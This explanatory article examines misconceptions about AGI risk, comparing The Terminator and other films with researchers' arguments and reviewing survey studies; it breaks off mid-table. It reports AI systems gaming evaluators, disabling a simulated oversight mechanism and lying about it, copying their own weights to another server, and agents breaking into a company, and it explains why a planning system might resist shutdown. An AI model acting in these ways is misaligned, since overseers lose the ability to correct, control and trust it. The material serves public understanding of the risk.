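# Popular misconceptions about AI and their effect on public understanding of AGI risk

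## What researchers mean by AGI risk and what counts as a misconception

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as writing text or recognising a face. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. AGI risk is the possibility that such a system, or a more capable one, causes catastrophic harm through its own actions or because people use it to do harm.

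Most people learn about AGI risk from films, news stories and self-described AI experts rather than from research. Self-described experts here means people who present themselves as authorities on AI without a record of research or engineering in the matter they speak on. Some of the information from these sources is wrong, either because it exaggerates what AI is or wants or because it dismisses dangers that researchers take seriously.

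A belief is a misconception if it conflicts with the evidence or attributes to researchers a claim they do not make. Neither side of an open disagreement among researchers counts as a misconception. Applying this standard requires knowing what researchers claim.

### The main terms

AGI has no single definition, so whether a claim that it has arrived or never will is right depends partly on the definition used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, defines it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the kinds of tests psychologists give to people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the systems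 tested in 2025 do not pass because their abilities are "jagged", with high scores on knowledge and very low scores on storing long-term memories. Newer models may score differently. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects all definitions of this kind, arguing that human cognition is not general either.

The well-educated-adult test also leaves out autonomous action. A system could pass it and do nothing until someone asks a question. An AI agent takes actions with tools over many steps, and it can cause trouble even if it is far less capable than AGI.

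Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future, but people use the term loosely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found writers on both sides of the debate switching between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential", and itself uses "existential" only for extinction.

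Misalignment means that a system pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it comes about. In the first, developers give the system an imperfect stand-in for what they want. This can lead to specification gaming, where the system scores well on the measure it was given while defeating the purpose of that measure. For example, when one research team used human feedback to improve a model's answers, the model got better at convincing the human evaluators but no better at answering correctly. In the second, the system learns the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

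An instrumental goal is something useful for almost any aim, such as staying switched on or gaining resources.

### The argument, step by step

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the usual case for extinction risk from misaligned AI roughly as follows.

1. People find it very hard to specify exactly what they want. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then could not eat.
2. Whatever final goal a system has, some instrumental goals will serve it: continuing to run, acquiring resources, becoming more capable, keeping the goal unchanged.
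3. AI may come to surpass human intelligence, perhaps quickly, if systems become able to improve themselves. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed this in 1965.
4. People will notice that a system is doing something they did not intend, and will try to correct it or shut it down. Shutdown would prevent the system from reaching its goal, so a system that plans well has a reason to resist.
5. If the system is far better than people at planning and persuasion, its resistance may succeed, and people may never regain control.

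*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a more cautious version of the argument that relies less on rapid self-improvement. Its six premises are that, by 2070, (1) it will become possible and affordable to build systems that outperform the best humans at powerful tasks, make plans, and model the world well enough to see what power would bring them; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) building safe ones will be much harder than building unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, doing over a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

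Each premise assumes the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. A reader who gave every premise 80% would get a total of about 26%, and serious doubt about any one premise lowers the total sharply. Carlsmith's own total was about 5%, which he raised to over 10% in May 2022. He called the original figure "highly-unstable" and subjective.

Neither version requires a machine that is angry, conscious or housed in a robot body. *Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a paper in the University of Cambridge's repository, rejects outright the idea that the problem is a system that becomes resentful and rebels. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan told Gizmodo that he does not think even human-level AI requires consciousness. A system's behaviour is enough for it to have a goal in the sense that matters for risk. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* gives the example of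 a heat-seeking missile, which is dangerous to the person it is chasing whether or not it has a sense of purpose. A system without a body could still use an internet connection to move money or pay people to act for it.

According to Bengio and colleagues, the argument requires all three of sufficient capability, a tendency to use it against human control, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. A highly capable system with no permissions is therefore a different case from a mediocre one that runs a power grid.

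### Misuse and present harms

People can also do terrible things with an obedient AI system. For example, someone might use it to design a pathogen. Swoboda and colleagues treat such misuse as a separate path to extinction, with different assumptions. It requires a malicious or careless person, and AI well below AGI might be enough. Evidence that models help criminals therefore doesn't show that models resist control, or vice versa.

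Bias, loss of privacy and lost jobs differ from AGI risk because they arise from systems already in use. Many of these harms occur when the software works as its owner intended. They may deserve more or less attention than AGI risk, but a news story that treats them and extinction as a single issue leaves readers unable to tell which claim the evidence supports.

### Reasonable grounds for doubt

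Many informed people reject the argument. Some experts think AI systems will never acquire the abilities it depends on, and others think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Part of the dispute is about evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) rated the theoretical case for power-seeking as relatively strong but the empirical evidence as weak, with some demonstrations in toy environments and no convincing real-world example. Laboratory evidence has grown since then. Bengio and colleagues describe models that, when told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. But researchers had designed those tests to elicit such behaviour, and Bengio and colleagues still judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. That judgement may be out of date, because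 their evidence ends in December 2025, before AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, disputes the fifth step. They argue that the important thing is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that people have always gained power through tools, including AI. AI should therefore be compared with people who use AI. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising, but doubt that capable systems must end up with dangerous amounts of power, because engineers have many ways to prevent it, including audits, automatic circuit breakers, and rules that give each program only the access its task requires.

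To their credit, they also made testable predictions. They wrote that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interest. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, describes these predictions as already false or soon to be. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, disputes, among other things, that control can be enough if the system's goals are wrong. If AI does become much better than people at persuasion, human overseers become a weak point and the sceptical case loses important support, though the engineering methods would still be worth having.

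Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute has a different objection. She does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. This disagreement is about whether a system that understands what people value would also act on it, and the coin experiment cannot settle that for systems far more capable than the agent in it. Carlsmith concedes that a favourite analogy, in which humans are to AI as chimpanzees are to humans, is "far from airtight". Unlike chimpanzees, which did nothing to steer human evolution, people design AI systems.

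Another complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find part of the causal argument weak. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they argue that the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. The complaint is about the effects of discussing the risk, so a person can accept it and still think the risk is real.

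Lists of AI myths often present contested forecasts as factual errors. ITIF (2016), a technology think tank in Washington, included the fear that AI will kill us in its list of myths, and a website called AI Myths has an entry headed *Superintelligence is coming soon*. Someone who thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive by 2030 is taking a position in an open debate, although anyone who claims to know that it will is overstating the evidence.

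### The Future of Life Institute's list, ten years on

The best-known list of misconceptions comes from the other side of the debate. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published it in about 2016, and most of it is still accurate.

| Myth | The Institute's correction | Does the correction hold in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| We know superhuman AI will come this century, or know it will not | Experts disagree, so nobody knows | Yes |
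| People who worry think it is only a few years away | Most of them expect decades at least | No |
| Only Luddites worry | Leading AI researchers worry too | Yes, more clearly than before |
| Safety research is hugely controversial | A small but real risk justifies modest spending | Yes, for research |
| The danger is AI turning evil or conscious | The danger is competence with the wrong goals | Yes |
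| The danger is robots | An internet connection is enough | Yes, but weapons are a separate worry |
| Machines cannot have goals | Goal-directed behaviour is enough | Yes |
| Machines cannot control people | Intelligence enables control | Partly |

The second entry is out of date, and repeating its correction today misdescribes the people the Institute wanted to defend. It was fair at the time, because the median guess for human-level AI among AI researchers at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico was 2045. Many of the people who worry, including some who run AI companies, now speak of years rather than decades. Bengio and colleagues consider a dramatic acceleration before 2030 plausible, though they also consider a plateau plausible.

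The misconception that only Luddites worry about AI is easier to rebut than it was. Governments from over 30 countries and international bodies nominated advisers to Bengio's review, and Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) devotes a section to assessing loss-of-control risk. Experts may be wrong, but ignorance of AI no longer explains their concern, if it ever did.

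The Institute's longer page, *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, qualifies the short list's treatment of robots. It names autonomous weapons as one of two likely routes to disaster. These weapons kill because someone programmed them to, so they are a form of misuse, and fearing them is not a misconception.

The last row is harder to classify as a misconception. The claim that machines cannot influence people is false, since experiments show that AI-generated text can change beliefs as effectively as human writing. But Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the Institute's reasoning that humans control tigers by being smarter and might lose control to smarter machines in the same way. The Institute therefore lists its own side of an ongoing debate as a correction.

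### Misconceptions that dismiss the danger

That list barely covers the errors now common among people who think the subject is silly. *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*, an academic's article for the Australian university UniSC, begins with the myth that AGI is only science fiction. Three related beliefs come up often.

One misconception is that AI only repeats its training text. During training, a model makes predictions, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of millions or billions of internal connections to reduce the error. Over many rounds, the model forms general patterns that it can apply to new material. Leading systems have solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, which memorization alone does not explain. The belief is partly right, because models can reproduce passages they have seen. A chatbot that writes about seizing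 power may be echoing stories in its training data, so its words are poor evidence of its goals.

Another misconception is that someone can always switch an AI system off. Developers usually can today if the system runs only on their own computers, but people have to maintain that ability. No one can switch off every copy of an open-weight model, because anyone can download its internal parameters and no one can recall the copies. An agent might also avoid being shut down if it could copy itself elsewhere first. In one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to a new server. However, the models in tests that Bengio and colleagues cite could not reliably complete other necessary steps, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks.

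The third misconception is that the worry comes from films. Films may well shape how people picture the danger, but the argument did not start with them. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Good all raised the worry, and Good's paper appeared 19 years before *The Terminator*.

### How survey wording affects answers

Evidence about what the public believes comes mostly from surveys, and the results can depend partly on how the questions are worded. An open question, such as "What, if anything, worries you about AI?", lets people answer in their own words. A closed question, such as "Which worries you most: job losses, privacy or human extinction?", gives them a list to choose from. Some people who would never have raised extinction themselves will choose it from the list.

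Priming means bringing a subject to mind before asking a question to see whether the answer changes. For instance, researchers might show half the respondents a clip from *The Terminator* before asking all of them how dangerous AI is. Framing means describing the same thing in different words or with a different emphasis. People may respond differently to "a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity" and "a 95% chance that it does not", even though the probability is the same.

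## The Terminator and the picture of a hostile robot

*The Terminator* is a 1984 American film, directed by James Cameron, about a robot in human form that travels back in time to kill a woman. Five more films followed, and the series is one of the first things many people mention when dangerous AI comes up. The robot, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, is a foot soldier for Skynet, the AI that sent it. Skynet is a network of military computers that the characters in the first two films talk about but never meet.

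In the 1984 film, a soldier from the future gives Skynet's history in one short speech. He explains that the American defence network was new, powerful and connected to everything, and that people trusted it with full control. It became intelligent, decided that all people were a threat and started a nuclear war. Its machines hunted the survivors until a human resistance broke its defences in 2029. Close to defeat, Skynet sent the robot back in time to kill the resistance leader's mother before he was born.

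*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) explains how the war began. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, and the military removes human decisions from strategic defence. Skynet learns quickly and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, it fires nuclear missiles at Russia, expecting Russia to fire back at the United States.

### Which features match the argument for AGI risk

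The attempted shutdown is the film's closest match to the argument for AGI risk, since people who make that argument also expect a system that plans well to resist being switched off. The film is also right about access, since Skynet can start a war only because the military connected it to the missiles and removed the people who might have refused to fire them.

In the first two Terminator films, Skynet attacks because people threaten it. Neither film shows it hating humanity, though many people remember it that way. This is close to the researchers' argument, except that in the argument staying switched on is only an instrumental goal, and the final goal could be as dull as managing a warehouse. The films never reveal what else Skynet wants, and it seems to value survival for its own sake, as an animal does. This is common in the genre. *Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (Saffari,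 Hosseini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 134 films, observes that fictional robots start wanting to survive once they become self-aware.

Skynet's awakening at 2:14 is more misleading. A viewer could reasonably conclude that AI is safe until it becomes conscious, and that this will happen at a particular moment. The argument for AGI risk doesn't depend on either idea. Skynet also goes from launch to self-awareness in 25 days. Researchers disagree about whether AI could improve that fast, so this timeline isn't a mistake, but it does reflect one side of the debate.

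The robots mislead too, although they matter less to the plot than the posters suggest. Skynet has no body in these two films. It kills most of its victims with missiles launched through a computer network, and uses the armed metal skeletons only later.

The war is the worst mismatch between the film and AGI risk. Humans fight Skynet for about three decades and win. A system far better than people at planning would have little reason to start a fight it could lose. Anyone who takes the film as a guide will expect a warning, a battle and a fair chance of victory.

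### The complaint that the image distorts

BBC News' *Why Terminator*, published the week *Terminator: Dark Fate* opened in 2019, quoted several AI researchers who worried that the films would mislead the public. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the technique behind today's AI, said that the films did not match how people build AI systems, and that the best systems of the time could not have controlled a mouse's body. Edward Grefenstette, then at Facebook, said that uncontrollable, all-powerful AI was "not going to happen", because progress was still limited to specific skills in controlled settings. Bengio thought that people should worry more about how humans abuse AI, for instance in surveillance and warfare.

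The researchers' complaint that the films give a false picture of the technology still holds, but their claim that the danger is remote is much weaker now. Grefenstette's reason no longer applies, because a single model can now write software, solve olympiad mathematics and hold a conversation. Bengio has also changed his emphasis. MIT Technology Review's *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (2016) featured him under a line saying that people who worry about dangerously intelligent machines misunderstand the state of computer science. Ten years later he was the lead author of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which treats loss of control as a serious risk. Quoting his 2019 remarks today as evidence that experts dismiss the danger therefore spreads a misconception.

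The researchers also disliked how some news outlets had illustrated stories about fairly small advances with stills from the films. Joanna Bryson, then at the University of Bath, suggested that journalists show the cubicles of the people who develop the software. The BBC's reporter conceded the point but asked whether readers would have clicked on the story without a picture of a killer robot.

The 2018 review *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* makes the complaint most fully. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, produced it with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, drawing on four workshops with more than 150 participants. According to the review, many British news outlets favour the Terminator as an image for AI safety, mostly for commercial reasons. Editors under time pressure use stock pictures that readers recognise,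 and studios pay for films that resemble earlier successes.

The review's main concern is that false fears misdirect debate. People preoccupied with humanoid robots may overlook biased decisions, loss of privacy and fragile digital infrastructure. They may picture automation as a robot replacing an individual worker and miss how new kinds of business change work. Politicians who share these fears, or respond to voters who do, may spend time regulating things that do not need regulation.

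These effects are plausible, but they are the judgements of workshop participants, and the review did not measure them. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of research published up to 2025, describes the influence of science fiction on lay people as complex and strongly dependent on context. According to the Royal Society's review, much of what AI stories depict is decades or even centuries away. The Society has since archived the project's page, *AI narratives*, with a warning that the content may not represent the latest thinking.

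In one of the review's own case studies, however, some participants thought that fear of nuclear power had helped, because it pushed the people who built reactors to take safety seriously. An inaccurate picture might therefore still have some good effects. Bryson similarly said in 2019 that the film might at least get people thinking about autonomous weapons.

Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, criticize exaggerated claims about AGI and think that pictures of robots threatening mankind help make such claims believable. If they are right, the Terminator leads people to overestimate what AI can already do as well as to fear it. However, their experiments examine patterns inside AI models and do not test the effect of the pictures.

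### The argument against fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argues in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that *The Terminator* is a bad place to start thinking about AI, even if it gets a few things right. Yudkowsky is one of the best-known advocates of the view that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, so he is not trying to play down the danger. The fallacy is to draw conclusions about the real world from fiction. Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, in *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, trace the phrase to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2003.

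He first argues that writers choose events that make a good story, and that such events are often unlikely. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pointed out that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. Such an extinction may be much more probable than a war that human heroes win against robots, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch".

Correcting for this bias would not be enough, because a novelist has to choose a single course of events, while a forecaster can give one outcome 30% and another 20%, or admit to not knowing. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a parody whose hero creeps through a spaceship holding a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. Stories need specific details, and each added detail makes the whole less likely to come true.

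He uses information theory to show how much reasoning people skip when they start from a film. Suppose a scenario is one of 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely possibilities. Each bit of evidence halves the number that remain, so 98 bits would narrow them to four and two more would identify the right one. Almost all the evidence is needed just to reach those four. A person who opens with "Will AI put us in capsules, like in *The Matrix*?" has skipped to the last step without the first 98 bits. The numbers are only illustrative, but this reasoning is why he objects to the question itself as well as to the answer "yes".

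Yudkowsky thinks that audiences remember *The Terminator* as if it were a historical case from another planet, though he does not claim that they believe what they see. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date the series gives for its nuclear war. But when he says "Suppose we build a very smart AI", people reply that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. He admits to doing the same thing himself. In a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people more intelligent, someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had such technology and was not especially powerful. Yudkowsky objected indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character's medical condition.

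The argument that a film's plot is no reason to expect an AI to attack works equally well against people who dismiss the risk because it resembles a film. Someone who says "That's just *The Terminator*" is pointing out where they have heard the idea before, which is no reason to think an AI won't attack.

Yudkowsky also claims that starting from a film skews the whole discussion, because people ask who would win instead of how many kinds of artificial mind are possible or how much depends on how people build the first ones. He may be right, but he gives no measurement of how much a film shifts anyone's judgement.

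### The case for accepting the comparison

skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks that people who warn about AI should stop denying that it is like *The Terminator*. The post opens with a disclaimer of any relevant expertise, and its argument depends mostly on what is in the films.

On a podcast in March 2021, the host, Matt Yglesias, played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether the threat was real. Piper answered that AI risk does not look much like *Terminator*, and that stories in which robots come to loathe humanity had damaged work on AI risk. skluug would have answered that the threat is real, except for the time travel.

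The case that AI risk resembles *The Terminator* rests on two claims: people may eventually create AI more powerful than themselves, and that AI may not share their goals. According to skluug, these claims make stories about rogue AI believable and are also why some researchers are worried. Telling people that the real concern has nothing to do with the films takes away a mostly sound frame of reference and leaves them feeling stupid.

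skluug then shows that the critics have the plot wrong. Piper was not the first to describe the machines as hateful. In a 2018 interview with Yudkowsky, the podcaster Sam Harris had used "the Terminator scenario" to mean AI that becomes malicious for no reason. But the speeches about Skynet in both films mention only threat and self-preservation. skluug suspects that the critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which an AI compares humanity to a plague.

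*2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) illustrates the researchers' argument better than either. HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spacecraft, turns against the crew when they discuss disconnecting it, because it thinks this would endanger the mission. Unlike Skynet, HAL has an aim beyond its own survival that a shutdown would stop it from achieving.

An article by Dylan Matthews for the news site Vox shows how a correction can go wrong. Matthews argued that an AI disaster would be creepier than *The Terminator*, drawing on two scenarios by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In one, AI systems seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuading people. Christiano replied in a comment that he had meant influence of every kind, with control of the military as a central example, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator". skluug adds that Matthews also misdescribed the film as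 a story in which people build Skynet to slaughter other people.

skluug grants several objections. The time travel is silly, but nobody who asks whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* is asking about time travel. The films barely show superintelligence, and their war is roughly a fair fight. To skluug this means that communicators should call the real risk "worse than Terminator". Some researchers also expect disasters that do not involve one system suddenly turning on everyone, and here the comparison fits only part of the field.

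skluug guesses that communicators reject the comparison to *The Terminator* because people find the film ridiculous and they don't want to sound ridiculous too. skluug argues that this is dishonest if the comparison is accurate, even when the speaker hasn't noticed doing it. It is also bad strategy, because the part people find ridiculous is the idea of AI exterminating humanity, which the speaker is about to describe. A listener who has just heard that the risk is nothing like the film will suspect either a misunderstanding or an attempt to hide something.

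As evidence that films can help, skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on asteroids. *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out after a comet had struck Jupiter, and political support for asteroid preparedness came at about the same time. This is weak evidence, because the comet was a real event that might have produced that support by itself. Ord was also not optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

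Skluug is right about the content of the films. "It's nothing like *The Terminator*" is false, and people who say it to correct a misconception are spreading another. Skluug also avoids Yudkowsky's fallacy by using the film to illustrate a claim and arguing for the claim separately.

skluug's argument is weaker where it assumes that people who ask "Is it like *The Terminator*?" mean "Could machines exterminate us?" Some surely do, but others are picturing metal skeletons with guns, and a plain "yes" will confirm that picture. Neither skluug nor the communicators the post criticises offer data on which group is larger. A slightly longer answer avoids the problem: an AI might well resist being switched off, as Skynet does, but it would not need to become conscious, hate anyone or build robots.

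### Other machines on screen

Most robots in film are human-shaped. Of the 108 different robots that Saffari and colleagues identified in their 134 films, 74 were humanoid, and 63 of those contained metal. Six of the 108 came from the *Terminator* series. The main requirement for including a film was a score above 5 on the film website IMDb, so the selection was not limited to the most highly rated films. Nearly all of the films were in English.

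The Royal Society's review offers three explanations for why fictional AIs often look human. People think of humans as the most intelligent animals and so imagine other intelligent beings in human form. Fictional machines often do human jobs, such as C-3PO's work as a translator and diplomat in *Star Wars*. And film is a visual medium that needs bodies, preferably those of actors. Novelists have more freedom. Iain M. Banks, for example, wrote a series about a society governed by benevolent AIs called Minds, which are spread across many machines.

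Hostile robots are less common on screen than human-shaped ones. Saffari and colleagues counted 59 robots in servant or assistant roles, and 49 of them stayed loyal to their owners. Viewers who learn about AI from films could therefore become too trusting as easily as too frightened. They could also overestimate what robots can do, because 68 of the 74 humanoids dealt with people almost as well as a person would.

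In *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with Samantha, an AI system that has a voice but no body. *Visions of AI in popular culture* contrasts the social dominance of the machines in *The Terminator* with the personal and emotional dominance in this film. *Her* is closer than *The Terminator* to how people use AI today, but it encourages viewers to take affectionate speech as proof of real feeling. It also ends reassuringly, with Samantha and the other AI systems outgrowing people and leaving. The argument for AGI risk is less reassuring, because a system with almost any goal would have some use for the computers and energy that people control.

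*Ex Machina* (2014) gets more of the argument about AGI risk right. A programmer has to judge whether Ava, a robot with a woman's face, has a mind like a person's. She wins his sympathy, uses him to escape and leaves him locked in. Ava succeeds by manipulation, which would work just as well through a screen, but the film attributes her success to her body. The Royal Society's review objects that the man who judges her intelligence is not an expert, and that his main qualification is that he will find her attractive.

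The same review contrasts the Terminator with Japanese characters, who appear more often as friends or tools. The equivalent stock image in Japan is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat. Mighty Atom, whom English speakers know as Astro Boy, was the friendly hero of a comic that ran from 1952 to 1968. These characters mislead in the opposite direction to Skynet, because they make kindness seem to come with intelligence, when engineers would have to work out how to build it in. Tetsujin-28, a giant robot from a 1956 comic, has no will of its own and obeys a remote control. The danger depends entirely on who holds the control, so the robot is a good illustration of misuse but not of misalignment.

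## Whether films change what people believe about AI

People who complain that *The Terminator* misleads the public assume that films change what audiences believe, but this is hard to establish. If a survey finds that people who watch films about robots are more afraid of robots, the films may have frightened them, or people who are already afraid may enjoy such films. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to watch different films, but few have done this. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and interviews, and it is stronger on how people picture AI than on what they expect from it.

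### The "killer robots" experiment

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person making each decision. Campaigners who want a treaty against them call them "killer robots", and defenders of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to scare the public. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether science fiction has that effect and described the results on the political science website Good Authority.

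They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. To test framing, they called autonomous weapons "killer robots" for some respondents but not for others. To test priming, they showed everyone a list of hit films and television series, several of them about killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the respondents answered this before giving their opinion of the weapons, and half afterwards.

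Neither change made a significant difference to the sample as a whole. Carpenter had found the same about wording in an earlier survey, where including "killer robots" in a ban campaign's name did not change support for it. She concluded that the weapons themselves, rather than the nickname, frighten people. Fixed opinions do not explain these results, because Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, found that support for the weapons rises when a survey presents them as more necessary, as he explained in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016).

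Young and Carpenter found that respondents who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The link was stronger among respondents who answered the film questions first, and it held only for the most devoted fans.

That link does not prove that films caused the opposition, because people who already distrusted machines may have chosen to watch such films. Fans may also know more about technology and have read about the weapons elsewhere. Other American surveys have linked watching science fiction with support for AI and other new technologies, which suggests that the genre does not simply make its audience afraid.

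The order of the questions was random, so the reminder probably strengthened opposition among the fans. This suggests that they think of films when they answer questions about weapons, but they could have formed their opinion in some other way. The result also comes from a small part of the sample, after the reminder had made no difference to the sample as a whole. Such results are more likely to be due to chance.

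The lack of an overall effect also doesn't rule out a long-term influence, because the experiment tested only a reminder of films that most Americans had known about for years. If four decades of films about killer robots have made the whole country more fearful, both halves of the sample were equally fearful to begin with, and comparing them would not reveal the change. Paul Scharre, who has written a book about autonomous weapons, wonders whether people would fear them at all if James Cameron had not made *The Terminator*. ICDS (2018), an Estonian think tank, quotes him approvingly, but surveys can't test the idea because there is no comparison group of Americans from a world without the film.

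Young and Carpenter also let people explain their views on autonomous weapons in their own words. Only a few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons. Most opponents of these weapons therefore seem to have real objections. But people do not always remember where an idea came from, and opposing a weapon that someone programmed to kill is different from believing that AGI could escape human control.

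### The imagination gap

Even if films do not change opinions much, they may limit what people can imagine. To find out, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest for *Envisioning AI futures*. None studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. Half the interviews took place between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and half between October 2024 and February 2025.

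The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with robots and AI, and a very good one, regardless of how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen. The distinction is useful because a person may be able to describe a robot war in detail and still think it will never happen.

The students found bad futures easy to describe. They talked about cities in flames, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do, and many of them named *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*. About a third used a title as shorthand for a whole scenario, including one student whose entire answer was "Like the Matrix!"

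The students described good futures more briefly and vaguely than bad ones. They imagined better healthcare, safer countries, and robots that wash the dishes. Few could think of a hopeful film, and many of their ideas were small improvements on things that already exist, such as smart homes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the imagination gap. They think the students wanted to imagine something better but had no stories to build on, whereas they knew plenty of disasters from science fiction.

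Films could influence students who had not seen them. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had also brought it up.

However, few students believed what they had seen. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six considered it entirely unrealistic. Most of the rest thought films exaggerate real problems, and they expected milder versions of those problems. Studies of other sciences have found similar attitudes. *Popular culture and genetics; friend, foe or something more complex?* reports that students learning about human genetics used films and magazines critically, picking out what they thought was true.

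The Budapest students typically placed film-like disasters 100 to 200 years in the future. A few had reacted against the gloom of the films and become more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film. One person in a focus group for *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a study of AI in healthcare, had probably first heard of AI from Arnold Schwarzenegger's films and had taken it for a fantasy. A survey that measures only fear would miss these reactions, which may matter more than fear for AGI risk. For example, someone who has learned from films that loss of control is a century or more away may see no reason to think about it now.

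In the interviews held before ChatGPT's release, science fiction was often students' main source of ideas about AI. Students interviewed afterwards relied more on their own experience with AI and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some thought fluent chatbots made the films look more plausible, while others thought using a chatbot showed how exaggerated the films were. The later interviews were with different students, which may explain part of the change.

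A small sample like this can show that a way of thinking exists and how it works, but not how common it is. This one is good evidence that someone can know the plot of *The Terminator* second-hand and use it to describe a bad future without believing it. Fifty of the 60 students is 83%, but the figure for all Hungarians, or even all Hungarian students, could be quite different. Vicsek and Pinter point out that young, educated people may be less afraid of AI than others and may have seen more dystopian fiction.

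The interviews also cannot show that films cause the gap. Disaster may be easier to describe than happiness on any subject, and several students said that a bad future makes a better story. Asking the same students about the future of, say, medicine or cities would have helped show whether the gap is specific to AI. The question may also have contributed to the gap, because it mentioned robots alongside AI, and the films are about robots.

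Vicsek and Pinter worry that people who cannot picture a good future with AI will be less able to work towards one. They recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and works backwards to find the steps that lead there. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also complained about the usual stories, but mainly because stories about superintelligence draw attention away from what AI can do now. The two complaints need different remedies, because a hopeful story about the distant future would not teach people how current systems work. Neither group of researchers measured whether a lack of stories changes how people vote or what governments do.

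### What larger surveys add

Asking people to imagine a very bad future invites them to borrow from films. They do so much less when asked simply what AI is. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people several years before ChatGPT, weighting the answers to represent the British population. They asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend, and 622 answered. About 42% gave a plausible description, such as computers that learn or make decisions, and 25% mentioned robots. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, two of whom named *The Terminator*.

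The robots may still have come from films, where AI usually has a body. Cave and colleagues consider this part of the explanation, but note that robotics and AI overlap as fields. They worry that the image of a robot draws attention away from biased software, a concern also raised in the Royal Society's review. Obozintsev, in a thesis at the University of Delaware, found that Americans also mentioned threatening computers and killer robots when they described AI in their own words. In an experiment in the same thesis, describing AI as either progress or a Pandora's box had little effect on people's opinions.

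Cave and colleagues then showed their British respondents eight statements about what AI might do, four based on common hopes and four on common fears. Respondents rated each statement on ten-point scales. The table includes only clear answers, meaning the three points closest to "concerned" on one scale and the three closest to "likely" on another.

| What AI might do | Had heard this | Concerned | Thought it likely |
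|---|---|---|---|
| Make people over-reliant on machines and replace humans in jobs and social life | 55% | 51% | 35% |
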